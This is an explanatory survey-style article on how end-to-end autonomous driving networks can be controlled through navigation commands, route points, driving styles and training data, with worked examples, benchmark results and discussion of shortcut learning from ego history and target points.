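# Controlling end-to-end driving systems through commands, labels, data and run-time limits

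## What an end-to-end driving policy is, and what it means to control one

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns input from a car's cameras and other sensors directly into a path for the car to follow, or into steering and acceleration. Engineers train the network as a whole, usually on recordings of human driving, instead of writing separate programs to find the lanes, track other cars and plan a way around them. The idea dates from the 1980s, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that it is now replacing the older approach of writing separate programs as the industry's main strategy.

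This change makes the driving harder to control. Nobody writes a rule for how such a network changes lanes, so there is no rule to edit. People can still try to influence the network from outside, for example by giving it a command or choosing the data it learns from. Research on controllability is about how much such attempts change the driving and how to verify that they do.

### What enters and leaves the network

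Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes an early example, a three-layer network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was a video image of 30 by 32 units, an 8-by-32 grid of readings from a laser range finder, and a single unit indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one curvature between sharp left and sharp right. The van followed the curvature of the most active output unit. After training on 1,200 artificial road images, the network drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second.

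Current policies take in much more. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the input may include several cameras, lidar, radar, maps, the car's own state, and some indication of the route, such as a command, a goal point or a sentence. Many policies also receive the ego history, which is the car's recent speed, acceleration and path. The output may still be steering and throttle, but it is now more often a path, a series of points for the car to reach at set future times, and a conventional controller works out the steering. Other software can check a path for collisions before the car moves, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone.

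Many of these networks contain recognizable internal maps of lanes, vehicles and free space. Guan and colleagues still count these networks as end-to-end because training couples the maps to the final driving.

A modular stack splits the same job among separately built and tested parts. Perception locates the road and its users, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control executes it. Each part has a clear objective, so engineers can trace faults fairly easily. According to Guan and colleagues, the weakness is in how information passes between the parts, because the planner may receive a delayed or simplified picture that lacks something the cameras captured.

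### Learning by imitation, and the fork in the road

The usual training method is imitation learning. The training data are pairs of an observation *o* (what the sensors recorded) and an action *a* (what the expert driver did). Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the task as a search for the network parameters θ that

minimize Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

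where F is the network and the loss measures how far its action lies from the driver's. In their own system the loss is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. The formula contains no term for safety and none for the passenger's wishes. It rewards resemblance to the recorded driver.

One known problem is drift. A policy that copies a good driver with small errors ends up in positions the driver never occupied, where it has no examples to follow. Pomerleau already wanted training data to show recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

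The other problem, which matters more for control, is that the formula assumes each observation has only one right action. This is nearly true on a plain stretch of road but false at a fork, where Pomerleau had already found that "the network may output two widely discrepant travel directions, one for each choice." The direction then often oscillated between the two, and the van followed the road badly.

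ALVINN's 45 output units could at least represent both branches at once. A network that outputs a single steering angle fails differently, by averaging them. Suppose half the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left at the fork and half steer 20 degrees right. For an output *s*, the average squared error is ½(s + 20)² + ½(s − 20)², which equals s² + 400. This is smallest at s = 0, which steers the car straight ahead between the two roads. Newer planners avoid this averaging by generating several candidate paths, but they still need a way to choose one.

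More data of the same kind would not help, because the images never contained the missing fact. Codevilla and colleagues describe the expert's action as a function of the observation and of a hidden state *h*, such as the driver's destination. They point out that a network without access to *h* might learn to turn cleanly and avoid collisions, but would still "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections." Their remedy, conditional imitation learning, adds a navigation command to the input. This lets the passenger send commands to the network but does not guarantee that the network uses them.

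### How researchers score the driving

An open-loop test uses recorded scenes. The policy predicts a path, and researchers compare it with the path that the human driver took. The commonest score is the average displacement error (ADE):

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖,

where p̂ₜ is the predicted position at time step *t*, pₜ is the recorded one, and T is the number of steps. A prediction that runs exactly half a meter to the side of the recorded path has an ADE of 0.5 meters. A faultless right turn, in a scene where the recorded driver happened to go left, has a large one.

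In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Researchers run most of these tests in simulation, often in CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving. There they score how much of a route the policy completes and how many infractions it commits.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real sensor recordings, falls between the two. It scores a proposed path for safety, progress and comfort, but the other road users do not react to the policy's car. *DriveE2E* (2025) also falls between them, but it has the policy drive on simulated camera images while the surrounding traffic replays recorded movements.

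A low ADE is evidence that a policy imitates faithfully, but not much evidence about whether it can recover from an error. A good CARLA score does reflect recovery, within the limits of the simulator's realism. The two scores can disagree, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites an experiment with 45 models as evidence that good open-loop results need not mean good driving.

Neither recorded scenes nor standard route tests show what the policy would have done at the same spot under a different request. A recorded scene comes with one drive and, at most, an instruction that fits that drive, while a standard route test gives the policy one set of directions and scores the trip.

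### Controllability as a response to intervention

That missing comparison supplies the definition. Let S be the scene, meaning everything the policy receives apart from the instruction, ego history included. Let L be the instruction and A the driving that follows. The quantity of interest is

P(A | do(L = l), S),

the distribution of actions when someone sets the instruction to *l* from outside and leaves the scene alone. Controllability is the degree to which this distribution moves toward what *l* asks for as *l* changes.

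The "do" distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) illustrates the difference with labels that annotators write after watching a finished drive. The label "turn left" predicts the left turn very well, but changing the label cannot alter a drive that is already over. For such a label L′, P(A | do(L′ = l′), S) is therefore P(A | S). An instruction spoken before the turn could have influenced the driver, but it may also share a cause with the turn, since the destination affects both what the navigator says and where the driver goes.

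A trained network is much easier to study than a human driver. Researchers can freeze its parameters, feed it the same images and ego history twice, swap only the instruction, and compare the two paths. Pomerleau made a small test of this kind on a different input. He replaced the range finder's readings with a constant, obstacle-free image and saw no noticeable loss in driving performance. The range finder was wired into ALVINN, and on that road it hardly mattered. (When the policy actually drives, only the starting scene stays the same, because the two runs soon put the car in different places.)

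An instruction controls a policy only if the policy's path changes to the one requested. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartender* that removing the instruction from SimLingo, a policy that accepts language, shifted its predictions by 2.5 meters on average. But SimLingo achieved paired success in only half of the pairs, where paired success means carrying out each of two feasible, mutually exclusive requests from the same starting scene.

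Defined this way, controllability differs from several things that resemble it.

A policy can drive well without reliably doing what it is asked. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a policy from the chip maker NVIDIA, on 30 pairs of opposed requests in reconstructed real scenes. The policy never collided or left the road, and it scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the reference path, but it did not complete both requests in any pair.

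A policy can closely predict the path a human driver took and still barely respond to a change of plan. Chen and colleagues measured an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.203 meters for LMDrive, a language-guided policy, but paired success of only 3.2%.

A human who takes the wheel replaces the policy's action but doesn't change how the policy responds to instructions. Codevilla and colleagues describe an earlier lane-following network whose driver had to take over for every lane change and every turn onto another road. The driver supervised the car constantly but had no way to tell the network where to turn.

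In control theory, a system is called "controllable" in a different sense, meaning that some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. A car on an empty lot can reach any position and heading, whichever network does the steering. This is a property of the vehicle, and it holds even if a passenger's requests have no effect on the steering.

### The car that always turns left, and the car that turns into a wall

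A policy that turns left at every junction will pass a test that only asks it to turn left. By the definition, however, the request does not control the policy, because the distribution of actions is the same under "turn left" as under "go straight". In a worked example by You et al., such a policy is given a balanced set of left and straight requests and scores 50 out of 100 on single requests but zero on pairs. Accidental success also occurs in practice. A version of Chen et al.'s policy with no language input fulfilled 20% of requests, although its path did not change by even a centimeter between instructions.

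A policy can complete a pair by chance. Suppose it ignores the request and, independently on each run, goes left with probability *q* and straight otherwise. You et al. calculate that it completes both halves of a pair with probability q(1 − q), which reaches 25% when *q* is one half. A few completed pairs are therefore weak evidence of controllability. Chance is also why the definition compares distributions of actions rather than single runs. This policy has the same distribution under every request, so it has no controllability.

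A car that obeys an order to turn into a wall is highly controllable by this definition, because the instruction changed the driving as the speaker intended. Controllability therefore cannot stand in for safety. You et al. accordingly limit instruction following to choices among safe, legal and feasible behaviors, and ask for an appropriate safe response to anything else. Policies rarely give one. You et al. gave six systems six requests each that conflicted with safety or feasibility. Two of the requests called for a refusal, and four called for a fallback or a restricted version of the request. LMDrive stayed safe in five of its six cases and completed both refusals, but no system, including LMDrive, carried out a fallback or a restricted version in any of the 24 trials that called for one. Across all six systems, only three of the 12 refusal trials succeeded.

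Making a policy less likely to follow bad instructions can also make it less likely to follow good ones. Chen and colleagues trained a gate, a component that estimates whether the scene supports the instruction and weakens the influence of language when it does not. With the gate, the policy carried out 14% of infeasible instructions, down from 53%. In a separate test, the share of feasible instructions it carried out also fell, from 62% to 44%. This trade-off may be particular to this design, but readers can see it only if both results are reported.

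Ordinary recordings can't be used to tell whether a policy ignores instructions or obeys them regardless of the scene. Chen and colleagues observe that each log holds one drive and an instruction that describes it, so both kinds of policy can fit the log equally well.

### The means of influence

The same test applies to the other things people can set from outside, besides spoken requests. A passenger or a navigation program can change the network's inputs while it drives, with a command, a point on the route or a sentence. Engineers can attach maneuver labels such as "yield" or "lane change" to the training drives and then use those labels to select a behavior. They can also add, remove or reweight the drives themselves, in which case the test compares two trained networks rather than two inputs to one network. Researchers can edit the network's internal activity as it runs, for instance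 by strengthening a feature associated with slowing down. A separate run-time checker can reject or replace the path the network proposes, which changes what the car does without changing the network's output.

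## Navigation commands as an input to the network

A navigation command is a value from a short fixed list, such as left, straight or right, that the network receives along with each camera image. It is the simplest way to influence an end-to-end policy, and commercial driving systems already use it.

### What the command adds to training

Codevilla and colleagues used a squared-error loss, which makes a network without commands average the steering angles recorded at a fork. The result is hardly better when most drivers choose the same branch. If 70% of the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left and 30% steer 20 degrees right, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 20 = −8, so the car steers 8 degrees left and follows neither road.

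Conditional imitation learning gives the network the command *c* as well, so that training is now a search for the parameters θ that

minimize Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ).

At the fork, this sum splits into two parts, one for each command. The drives with the command "left" average −20 degrees and those with "right" average +20. A network that outputs those two angles has no error left, because it averages only over drivers who were going the same way.

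A standard identity shows how much a command is worth in any given scene. With Var for variance and E for the mean,

Var(a | o) = E[Var(a | o, c) | o] + Var(E[a | o, c] | o).

The left side is the error a network without commands can't avoid, 336 in the example. The first term on the right is the part that remains once the network has the command, because drivers who all turn left still differ in speed and in how wide they swing. The second term is the part the command removes. On an empty straight road this term is close to zero, since drivers do much the same thing whichever turn comes next. Most recorded driving is like this, so most of the training data does little to teach the network to use the command.

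The command needs to describe only part of what the driver intends. Codevilla and colleagues compare it to a turn signal. While recording, their driver pressed a steering-wheel button for continue, left, straight or right as soon as the intended action at an intersection became clear. Because the driver pressed the button before turning, the network learned from commands that a passenger or route planner could also give in time.

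### An extra input or a switch

Codevilla and colleagues tried two ways of feeding the command into the network. In the simpler one, separate modules process the image, the car's current speed and the command. The network joins their outputs into one vector, and a control module turns this vector into steering and acceleration. This design doesn't force the control module to use the command. If training leaves the weights on the command's part of the vector near zero, the command has almost no effect on the driving.

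The other design, the branched network, removes the command from the vector and uses it as a switch. The image and the speed feed a shared representation J, and each command *k* has its own output head A^k, so that

F(image, speed, command k) = A^k(J(image, speed)).

A training example labelled "left" updates the left-turn head and the shared layers, but not the other heads, so the left-turn head never trains on right turns. Codevilla and colleagues also put equal numbers of examples for each command in every training batch, so that lane following would not dominate training.

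Branching guarantees that changing the command switches to a different head, but not that the head does what its name suggests. Each head learns whatever drivers did under its command, so two heads with similar training drives will behave alike. Branching also works only for a finite list of commands, and each added command needs its own head and training examples. The simpler design can accept continuous values, such as a distance or a direction.

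### Results in simulation and on a small truck

The study is now mainly of historical interest. The network used images of 200 by 88 pixels and imitated a human driver who ignored traffic lights and stop signs. The researchers trained it on two hours of driving in one of the CARLA simulator's two towns. For about 12 minutes of this, they injected steering errors and recorded the driver's corrections to give the network examples of recovery.

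The test used 50 routes in each town, with the start and goal of each route at least a kilometer apart. A planner issued turn commands along the way. A run succeeded if the car reached the goal in time. Collisions and lane departures counted as infractions.

| Network | Success, training town | Success, test town | Km per infraction, training / test town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 / 1.18 |
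| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 / 1.30 |
| Vector to the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 / 1.22 |
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 / 0.89 |
| Branched, no steering-noise data | 56% | 22% | 1.31 / 0.54 |
| Branched, no image augmentation | 80% | 0% | 4.03 / 0.36 |
| Branched, shallower network | 46% | 14% | 0.96 / 0.42 |

In the training town, a network without commands reached the goal on 20% of routes, since it succeeds only when the turns it takes happen to match the route. Networks with commands reached the goal on 78% or 88% of routes, depending on how the network used the command. This is good evidence that the commands steered the car, although it comes from comparing separately trained networks rather than from giving one network different commands.

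The case for branching is weaker on these figures. The branched network completed five more routes out of 50 in the training town and six more in the test town, but the network that took the command as an input drove further between infractions in both towns.

In the training town, the network with no command drove the farthest per infraction, at 5.76 km. Codevilla and colleagues call the comparison misleading, because a network that doesn't have to reach a particular place can take the easier road at each intersection. A policy's driving score can therefore get worse when it starts following commands.

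The last three rows of the table show how much the network's ability to follow commands depends on ordinary driving skill. The command and the switch were the same in every case. Without the 12 minutes of steering noise, the branched network's success in the test town fell from 64% to 22%. Without image augmentation (random changes to brightness, contrast and the like during training), it completed no route there.

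On a real vehicle, branching had a clearer advantage. Codevilla and colleagues trained a one-fifth-scale truck on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area and tested it on a course with 14 intersections. A truck that missed a turn got a second try, and only a second miss counted. Over three runs, the branched network had no counted misses, though it may have missed some turns on the first try, and it needed 0.67 human interventions per run. The network with the command as an input missed 11.1% of its turns and needed 2.33 interventions per run. When trained without the steering-noise data, the branched network missed 24.4%.

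### Commands on city streets

Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, applied the method to a full-size car in a European city. Their company, Wayve, collected about 30 hours of human driving over six months. The command (go straight, turn left or turn right) entered the network as an input rather than as a switch, and feeding it in at several stages made the network more robust. The team worked out the commands afterwards from the route each driver had taken, so nobody had to press a button during the drives.

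The test used two routes of about a kilometer each, dense with intersections, and a safety driver took over when the car drove badly. The three main models differed in what they could see:

| Model | Left turns completed | Right turns completed |
|---|---|---|
| One forward camera | 74% of 31 | 87% of 31 |
| Three cameras | 70% of 23 | 86% of 36 |
| Three cameras and optical flow | 78% of 32 | 82% of 34 |

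Optical flow is an estimate of how things move between one image and the next. With so few turns, the differences between the models mean little. But every model failed at a substantial share of the turns, even though Hawke and colleagues had picked routes to suit the commands.

Hawke and colleagues separately recorded turns in which the car disobeyed the command, for instance by driving straight on when told to turn left, and turns in which it attempted the correct turn but could not finish it. The single-camera model systematically made the first kind of error, tending to drive straight past narrow side roads. Hawke and colleagues attribute this to the forward camera's field of view, which did not cover that part of the scene, so the network received the command but no image of the road it referred to. The models with three cameras mostly avoided this mistake, although their overall success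 at turning was about the same.

A single-camera model trained on half the recordings also completed fewer turns, with 54% of 19 left turns and 50% of 16 right turns. The full single-camera model did much better in Wayve's own simulator than on the street, which is a reason to read the CARLA percentages with some caution.

### What each form of command leaves open

A turn command doesn't specify where the turn is. If two side streets lie close together, "left" could mean either, and a list of three directions can't describe the third exit of a roundabout. Hawke and colleagues kept to grid-like streets for this reason and said they would prefer a richer description of the route. The command also omits the lane, the speed and the moment to start turning.

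Adding distance solves part of this. At one point, comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, gave its network a list of 50 entries, each meaning left, straight or right. The list covered the route from 500 meters behind the car to 500 meters ahead, in 20-meter steps. It showed how far away the turn was, but still not which lane to take.

A point gives a location instead of a direction. Codevilla and colleagues tested a crude version, the "vector to the goal". The network always had an accurate vector to its destination but did only slightly better than a network with no command. The vector contained nothing about the roads in between, and the car eventually left the road, cutting across toward the goal. Points spaced along the planned route avoid that problem. They specify which street to take, and often which lane, but not the speed or how to handle a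 parked truck. They can also be too informative. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) lists "target point bias", roughly a habit of steering by the point and neglecting the road, as one of two key challenges in training driving policies.

A drawn map can show junction shapes that no short list of directions covers. For the demonstration drive in *A drive to Taco Bell* (2022), comma.ai drew the route on a map image, and a small network turned the image into a vector that the driving policy took as an input. This input lacked lane information and did not reach far enough ahead for the policy to prepare for an exit, so the engineers added two hand-written rules. After passing an on-ramp, the car should change lanes once, in case its lane was about to become an exit. When approaching its own exit, it should keep changing lanes toward it until no adjacent lane was visible. The engineers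 called these rules "undeniably not robust" to the variety of real highways.

Speed and style commands specify how to drive, not where to go. Anyone can check a target speed against the speedometer, but it leaves open how hard to brake and whether to overtake. A style covers more but is harder to define precisely. For the same demonstration, comma.ai classified drivers in its fleet by how sharply they accelerated, braked and cornered, trained the policy to take a driving style as an input, and chose the most "chill" setting. Such a command tells the policy to drive like the people in that group, so the policy may also copy other habits of theirs that nobody requested.

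The network also learns what to do when it gets no command, based on what drivers did when the recordings showed none. An early version of openpilot sometimes took highway exits that nobody had requested because comma.ai's labelling software had missed some of the exits in the training drives. The network therefore had examples of drivers leaving the highway without a command. The engineers improved the labels and also taught the software which branch of a fork is the default. They treated a branch as the default if people wouldn't signal to take it, since drivers often use a blinker to take an exit and almost never to pass one.

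### Commands in openpilot and in Tesla's cars

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) defines comma.ai's driving policy as a function from recent camera images and past actions to the next action, with no command input. The software that comma.ai ships, openpilot, does have a command input, called "desire". According to the December 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.10.3*, the policy encodes a desire signal for "lane changes, turns, etc." together with its visual features and a setting for driving on the left or the right. The driver commands a lane change with the blinker. On cars with blind-spot monitors, openpilot blocks a commanded lane change if the monitor detects another vehicle.

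comma.ai released the drawn route map to users in 2023 as an experimental feature and withdrew it the next year. *openpilot 0.9.7* (2024) attributes the withdrawal to the policy's limited ability to execute the maneuvers a route required, which made the feature unreliable. Schäfer (2024), who leads comma.ai's autonomy team, adds in *Autonomy* that the feature was slowing down work on speed control, the company's first priority. He promised to restore navigation once its absence causes most user takeovers. The notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), which introduced a policy trained entirely inside a learned simulator, mention neither the return of navigation nor any change to the desire input, the simpler command that outlasted the map.

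Tesla's system accepts a destination, a turn signal and a speed profile. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter in the Model S owner's manual, the turn signal requests a lane change on a multi-lane road and a turn on a city or residential street. A city street with several lanes fits both descriptions, and the manual doesn't specify which applies. If the driver enters no destination, the car either suggests one or follows "the most probable driving path".

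As of 2026, Tesla offers five speed profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill tends to use slower lanes and makes few lane changes, and Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still, with even more lane changes. Speed also depends on posted limits, surrounding traffic, navigation data and records from other Teslas. For Model S cars built between 2012 and 2020, Tesla lists only Chill, Standard and Hurry, plus a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage relative to the detected speed limit.

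On newer cars, profiles have partly replaced the exact offset that drivers used to set. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, records that the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now selects a profile instead. The same update added the Sloth and Mad Max profiles and gave the chosen profile "a stronger impact on behavior". When Tesla introduced its first profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that the difference between them was not very apparent in normal driving. It also reported that choosing Average or Assertive allowed the car to roll through stops illegally.

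Tesla's manual describes what a profile does but not how it works. A profile might be an input to the network, like comma.ai's style setting, or a limit that other software places on the network's output, or both. An outsider could still measure its effect by driving the same road in similar traffic under two profiles and comparing speeds and lane changes. Only Sloth's results could be checked against a definite standard, the speed limit. The manual defines Hurry and Mad Max only as faster than another profile, without saying by how much.

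## Why a policy ignores a command or leans on it too heavily

Training determines how much a network uses its command input, and it rewards any mix of inputs that reproduces the recorded driving. The network can therefore ignore the command if the images or the car's own motion already reveal the turn. If the command predicts the recorded path more easily than the images do, the network may follow the command and make too little use of what the images show of the road.

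### One scene, one command

Each recorded scene comes with one command and one action. The table shows a made-up dataset of three crossroads and the output of two networks that fit it. One network uses the command, while the other ignores it and recognizes the place.

| Scene | Command | Recorded action | Network that reads the command | Network that recognizes the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads by a gas station | Left | Left | Left | Left |
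| Crossroads by a school | Straight | Straight | Straight | Straight |
| Crossroads by a park | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Test: crossroads by the gas station | Right | None | Right | Left |

Both networks reproduce the three recordings perfectly and differ only in the last row, where someone asks for a right turn at a place where the recorded driver turned left.

In the variance identity for commands, the term that measures a command's value is zero if each observation comes with only one command. Large datasets reduce this problem because drivers take different turns at similar-looking junctions. But a network can often infer the turn from the car's lane, and when it can't, "straight" is usually a good guess.

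Poor labels make the command even less useful. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that real-world datasets infer the command from the path the driver later took. In one roundabout, a car going forward moved so far sideways that it was labelled "turn left". In another scene, a driver changed lanes early for a distant turn, but the label was still "go forward".

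The same team varied the command given to TransFuser, a widely used policy that combines camera and lidar data, and scored it on NAVSIM. It got 84.0 out of 100 with the true command, 84.4 with no command and 84.7 with random ones. Always giving it the same command, whether left, right or forward, made almost no difference either.

A safe drive down the wrong road may lose few points on NAVSIM, so these scores don't prove that TransFuser's path stayed the same. Individual scenes are more informative and contain both kinds of failure. At an open intersection where the recorded driver turned right, TransFuser did not carry out "go forward" or "turn left". At a roundabout where the driver went left, the command "turn right" produced a path against the flow of traffic.

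Hua and colleagues replaced the command with points along the planned route plus turn-by-turn directions like those of a navigation app, and TransFuser's score rose to 85.5. Some of that gain may come from the road geometry in the points rather than from following directions more closely. The test still used one route per scene, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Ego history gives the turn away

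Drivers slow down before a turn and may already have begun to steer, so a network that receives ego history can often predict the turn without the command. This is a case of causal confusion, in which a network learns to rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose camera image includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recorded driving closely, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

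More formally, the expert's action Aᵗ at time *t* depends on only some parts of the state Xᵗ. The other parts can still correlate with Aᵗ because the previous state and action influence all of Xᵗ. This correlation also holds in the recordings that engineers set aside to check the network, so the check doesn't reveal whether the network relies on it. Once the network drives, its own past actions shape the state and the correlation can break. The network needs to learn p(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the expert's response when someone sets the state from outside. For example, switching on the dashboard light by hand would not make the expert brake.

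De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two networks of the same design, only one of which received the car's past path. The network that received the path predicted held-out recordings better. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance of the other network and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the results varied widely.

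Their remedy is to train one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs hidden, then find which inputs matter by trying out the subsets in the environment or asking an expert about selected situations. It worked in simple control tasks and several video games, but they didn't test it on realistic driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a narrower case, the "copycat problem", in which the misleading input is the driver's previous action and the network learns to repeat it.

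*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure, the "inertia problem". In the recordings, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so a network that receives its own speed learns to stay stopped and may not set off again. In their CARLA tests, more training data made this failure more common, and 10 hours of driving gave better results than 100 in most conditions. The network needs its speed to judge when to accelerate or brake, so they kept the input and also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

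In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined nuScenes, a dataset of real drives that was then the usual open-loop test. They trained a small network on the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and command, without images. Its average error was 0.35 meters. UniAD and VAD, two much larger policies that use cameras, had errors of 0.46 and 0.37 meters when their planners also received the car's status. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, and on a straight road a car's current motion is a good guide to where it will be in three seconds.

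They then disturbed VAD's inputs. Blank images raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters, while halving the reported speed raised it to 3.19 meters. Part of the increase from halving the speed is reasonable, since a slower car covers less ground. The small effect of the blank images is stronger evidence of a shortcut, although the images did matter somewhat. Without them, the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%.

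NAVSIM's designers filtered out easy scenes partly in response to such findings, but the problem remains. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the current camera images of a policy called DrivoR with stored features from earlier drives at the same place, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic. The policy scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with live cameras and 72.9 with neither live images nor stored features. In most cases where it stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, the car was already braking when the test began. Losing live images lowered performance much more on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark where the car's initial status is uninformative.

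Newer policies that write out their reasoning rely on ego history too. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed one input at a time from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. Removing ego history changed the planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In 120 unusual scenes, such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about twelve.

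This reliance can be dangerous. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Cercola and colleagues could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the network's internal visual features, so the policy had the information but didn't act on it strongly enough. In 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, it slowed by about 2 meters per second on average and still touched the vehicle in 13 of them.

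For sideways motion, the cameras had much more influence relative to ego history. Ego history may therefore compete more with requests to slow down than with requests to turn, but this is only a guess because the experiment did not vary the navigation command.

One group of remedies limits the network's access to information about the car's motion. During training, Hua and colleagues hide each part of the car's status from their model with 50% probability. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a separate planning branch that relies only on the surroundings. Its network also builds its map of the scene without using the car's status.

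Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion explains these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that instead blamed the drift caused by a policy's own actions. It adds that each instance of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another instance. The general remedy is DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the policy reaches by itself, but this is expensive. The disagreement matters less for commands, because a policy that plans the same path for "left" and "right" from one frozen scene has ignored the command before any drift could occur.

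### Route points as a shortcut

Many policies in CARLA receive target points, which are positions in the center of the lane along the planned route, about 30 meters apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained TransFuser once with target points and once with discrete commands. The version trained with commands completed 56% of the route on average and went off route 0.86 times per kilometer, while the version trained with target points completed 84% and never went off route.

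The recorded expert always drives through the points that mark the route, so steering toward the nearest one works well on the training data. It also corrects drift. If the car is one meter off center and the next point is 10 meters ahead, aiming at the point means turning by about 6 degrees, which brings the car back to the middle of the lane. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, its planned path bent toward the nearest point, although the policy had no training in such recoveries.

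The same rule fails when the next point is around a corner. Suppose the road runs 20 meters ahead and then 20 meters to the left. A straight line to the point leaves the road and passes 14 meters from the corner. TransFuser and another policy, TCP, made milder versions of this mistake, cutting turns and driving into the opposing lane.

TransFuser's internal map of the road was quite accurate in the scene where this happened. Jaeger and colleagues suspect the problem was in the step between the map and the planner, which averaged the features over the whole area and so lost the information about where things were. When they replaced the averaging with an attention mechanism that preserves location, route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Training on shifted and rotated camera views, from which the network learns to recover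 from steering errors, reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometer.

Policies that made better use of the scene still relied too heavily on the target point. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that these policies steered toward a target point in the next lane regardless of other vehicles, and steered toward the point even when it lay inside an obstacle. If the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path sometimes broke down completely.

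Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why the policy heads straight for its target point. A single point doesn't specify how to get there, for example when to change lanes, so a straight path is an easy guess. The policy also received the point late, in a small final component that had little opportunity to combine it with the scene. Feeding the point in earlier raised the CARLA driving score from 34.1 to 40.7 on long routes and from 84.9 to 87.3 on Bench2Drive. Adding the previous and next points raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3, though this second gain on long routes is within the variation between training runs.

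After the change, cars went off route more often because they no longer snapped back toward the points after an error. The policy was already poor at recovering by itself, but this was hard to see while it used the shortcut.

A policy can also rely too heavily on a discrete command, especially one that arrives early. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a scene in which the road bends left shortly before the route turns right. The policy SparseDrive acts on the "right" command immediately and plans a path into the lane divider, although the command referred to the turn after the bend. This single example doesn't show how common the error is.

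### NavControl: every feasible command at the same intersection

*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Wu, Steiner and colleagues at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, introduces NavControl, a dataset with several commands for each scene. They started with NAVSIM's recordings and followed the map ahead of each car to the first intersection with exits in at least two directions. An exit more than 30 degrees to one side counts as a left or right turn, and any other exit counts as straight. They kept only intersections within about two seconds' travel, because NAVSIM scores four seconds of driving.

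The resulting dataset has 14,918 intersections and 34,268 feasible commands. The test set contains 1,512 of these intersections, with 3,531 commands. For each command, including those for directions the recorded driver never took, the team worked out a route and scored 4,096 candidate paths against it in simulation.

Their compliance score, NAVI, is 1 if the last point of the planned path lies on a lane of the commanded route and 0 if it doesn't. Any suitable parallel lane counts. The Controllability Measure, CM, combines compliance with driving quality:

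CM = (1/|C′|) Σ_c NAVI(Tᶜ) × PDM(Tᶜ),

where C′ is the set of feasible commands at an intersection, Tᶜ is the path the policy plans under command *c*, and PDM is NAVSIM's driving score. That score is

PDM = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. Only progress has any connection to the route, and it gives partial credit to a path that goes the wrong way.

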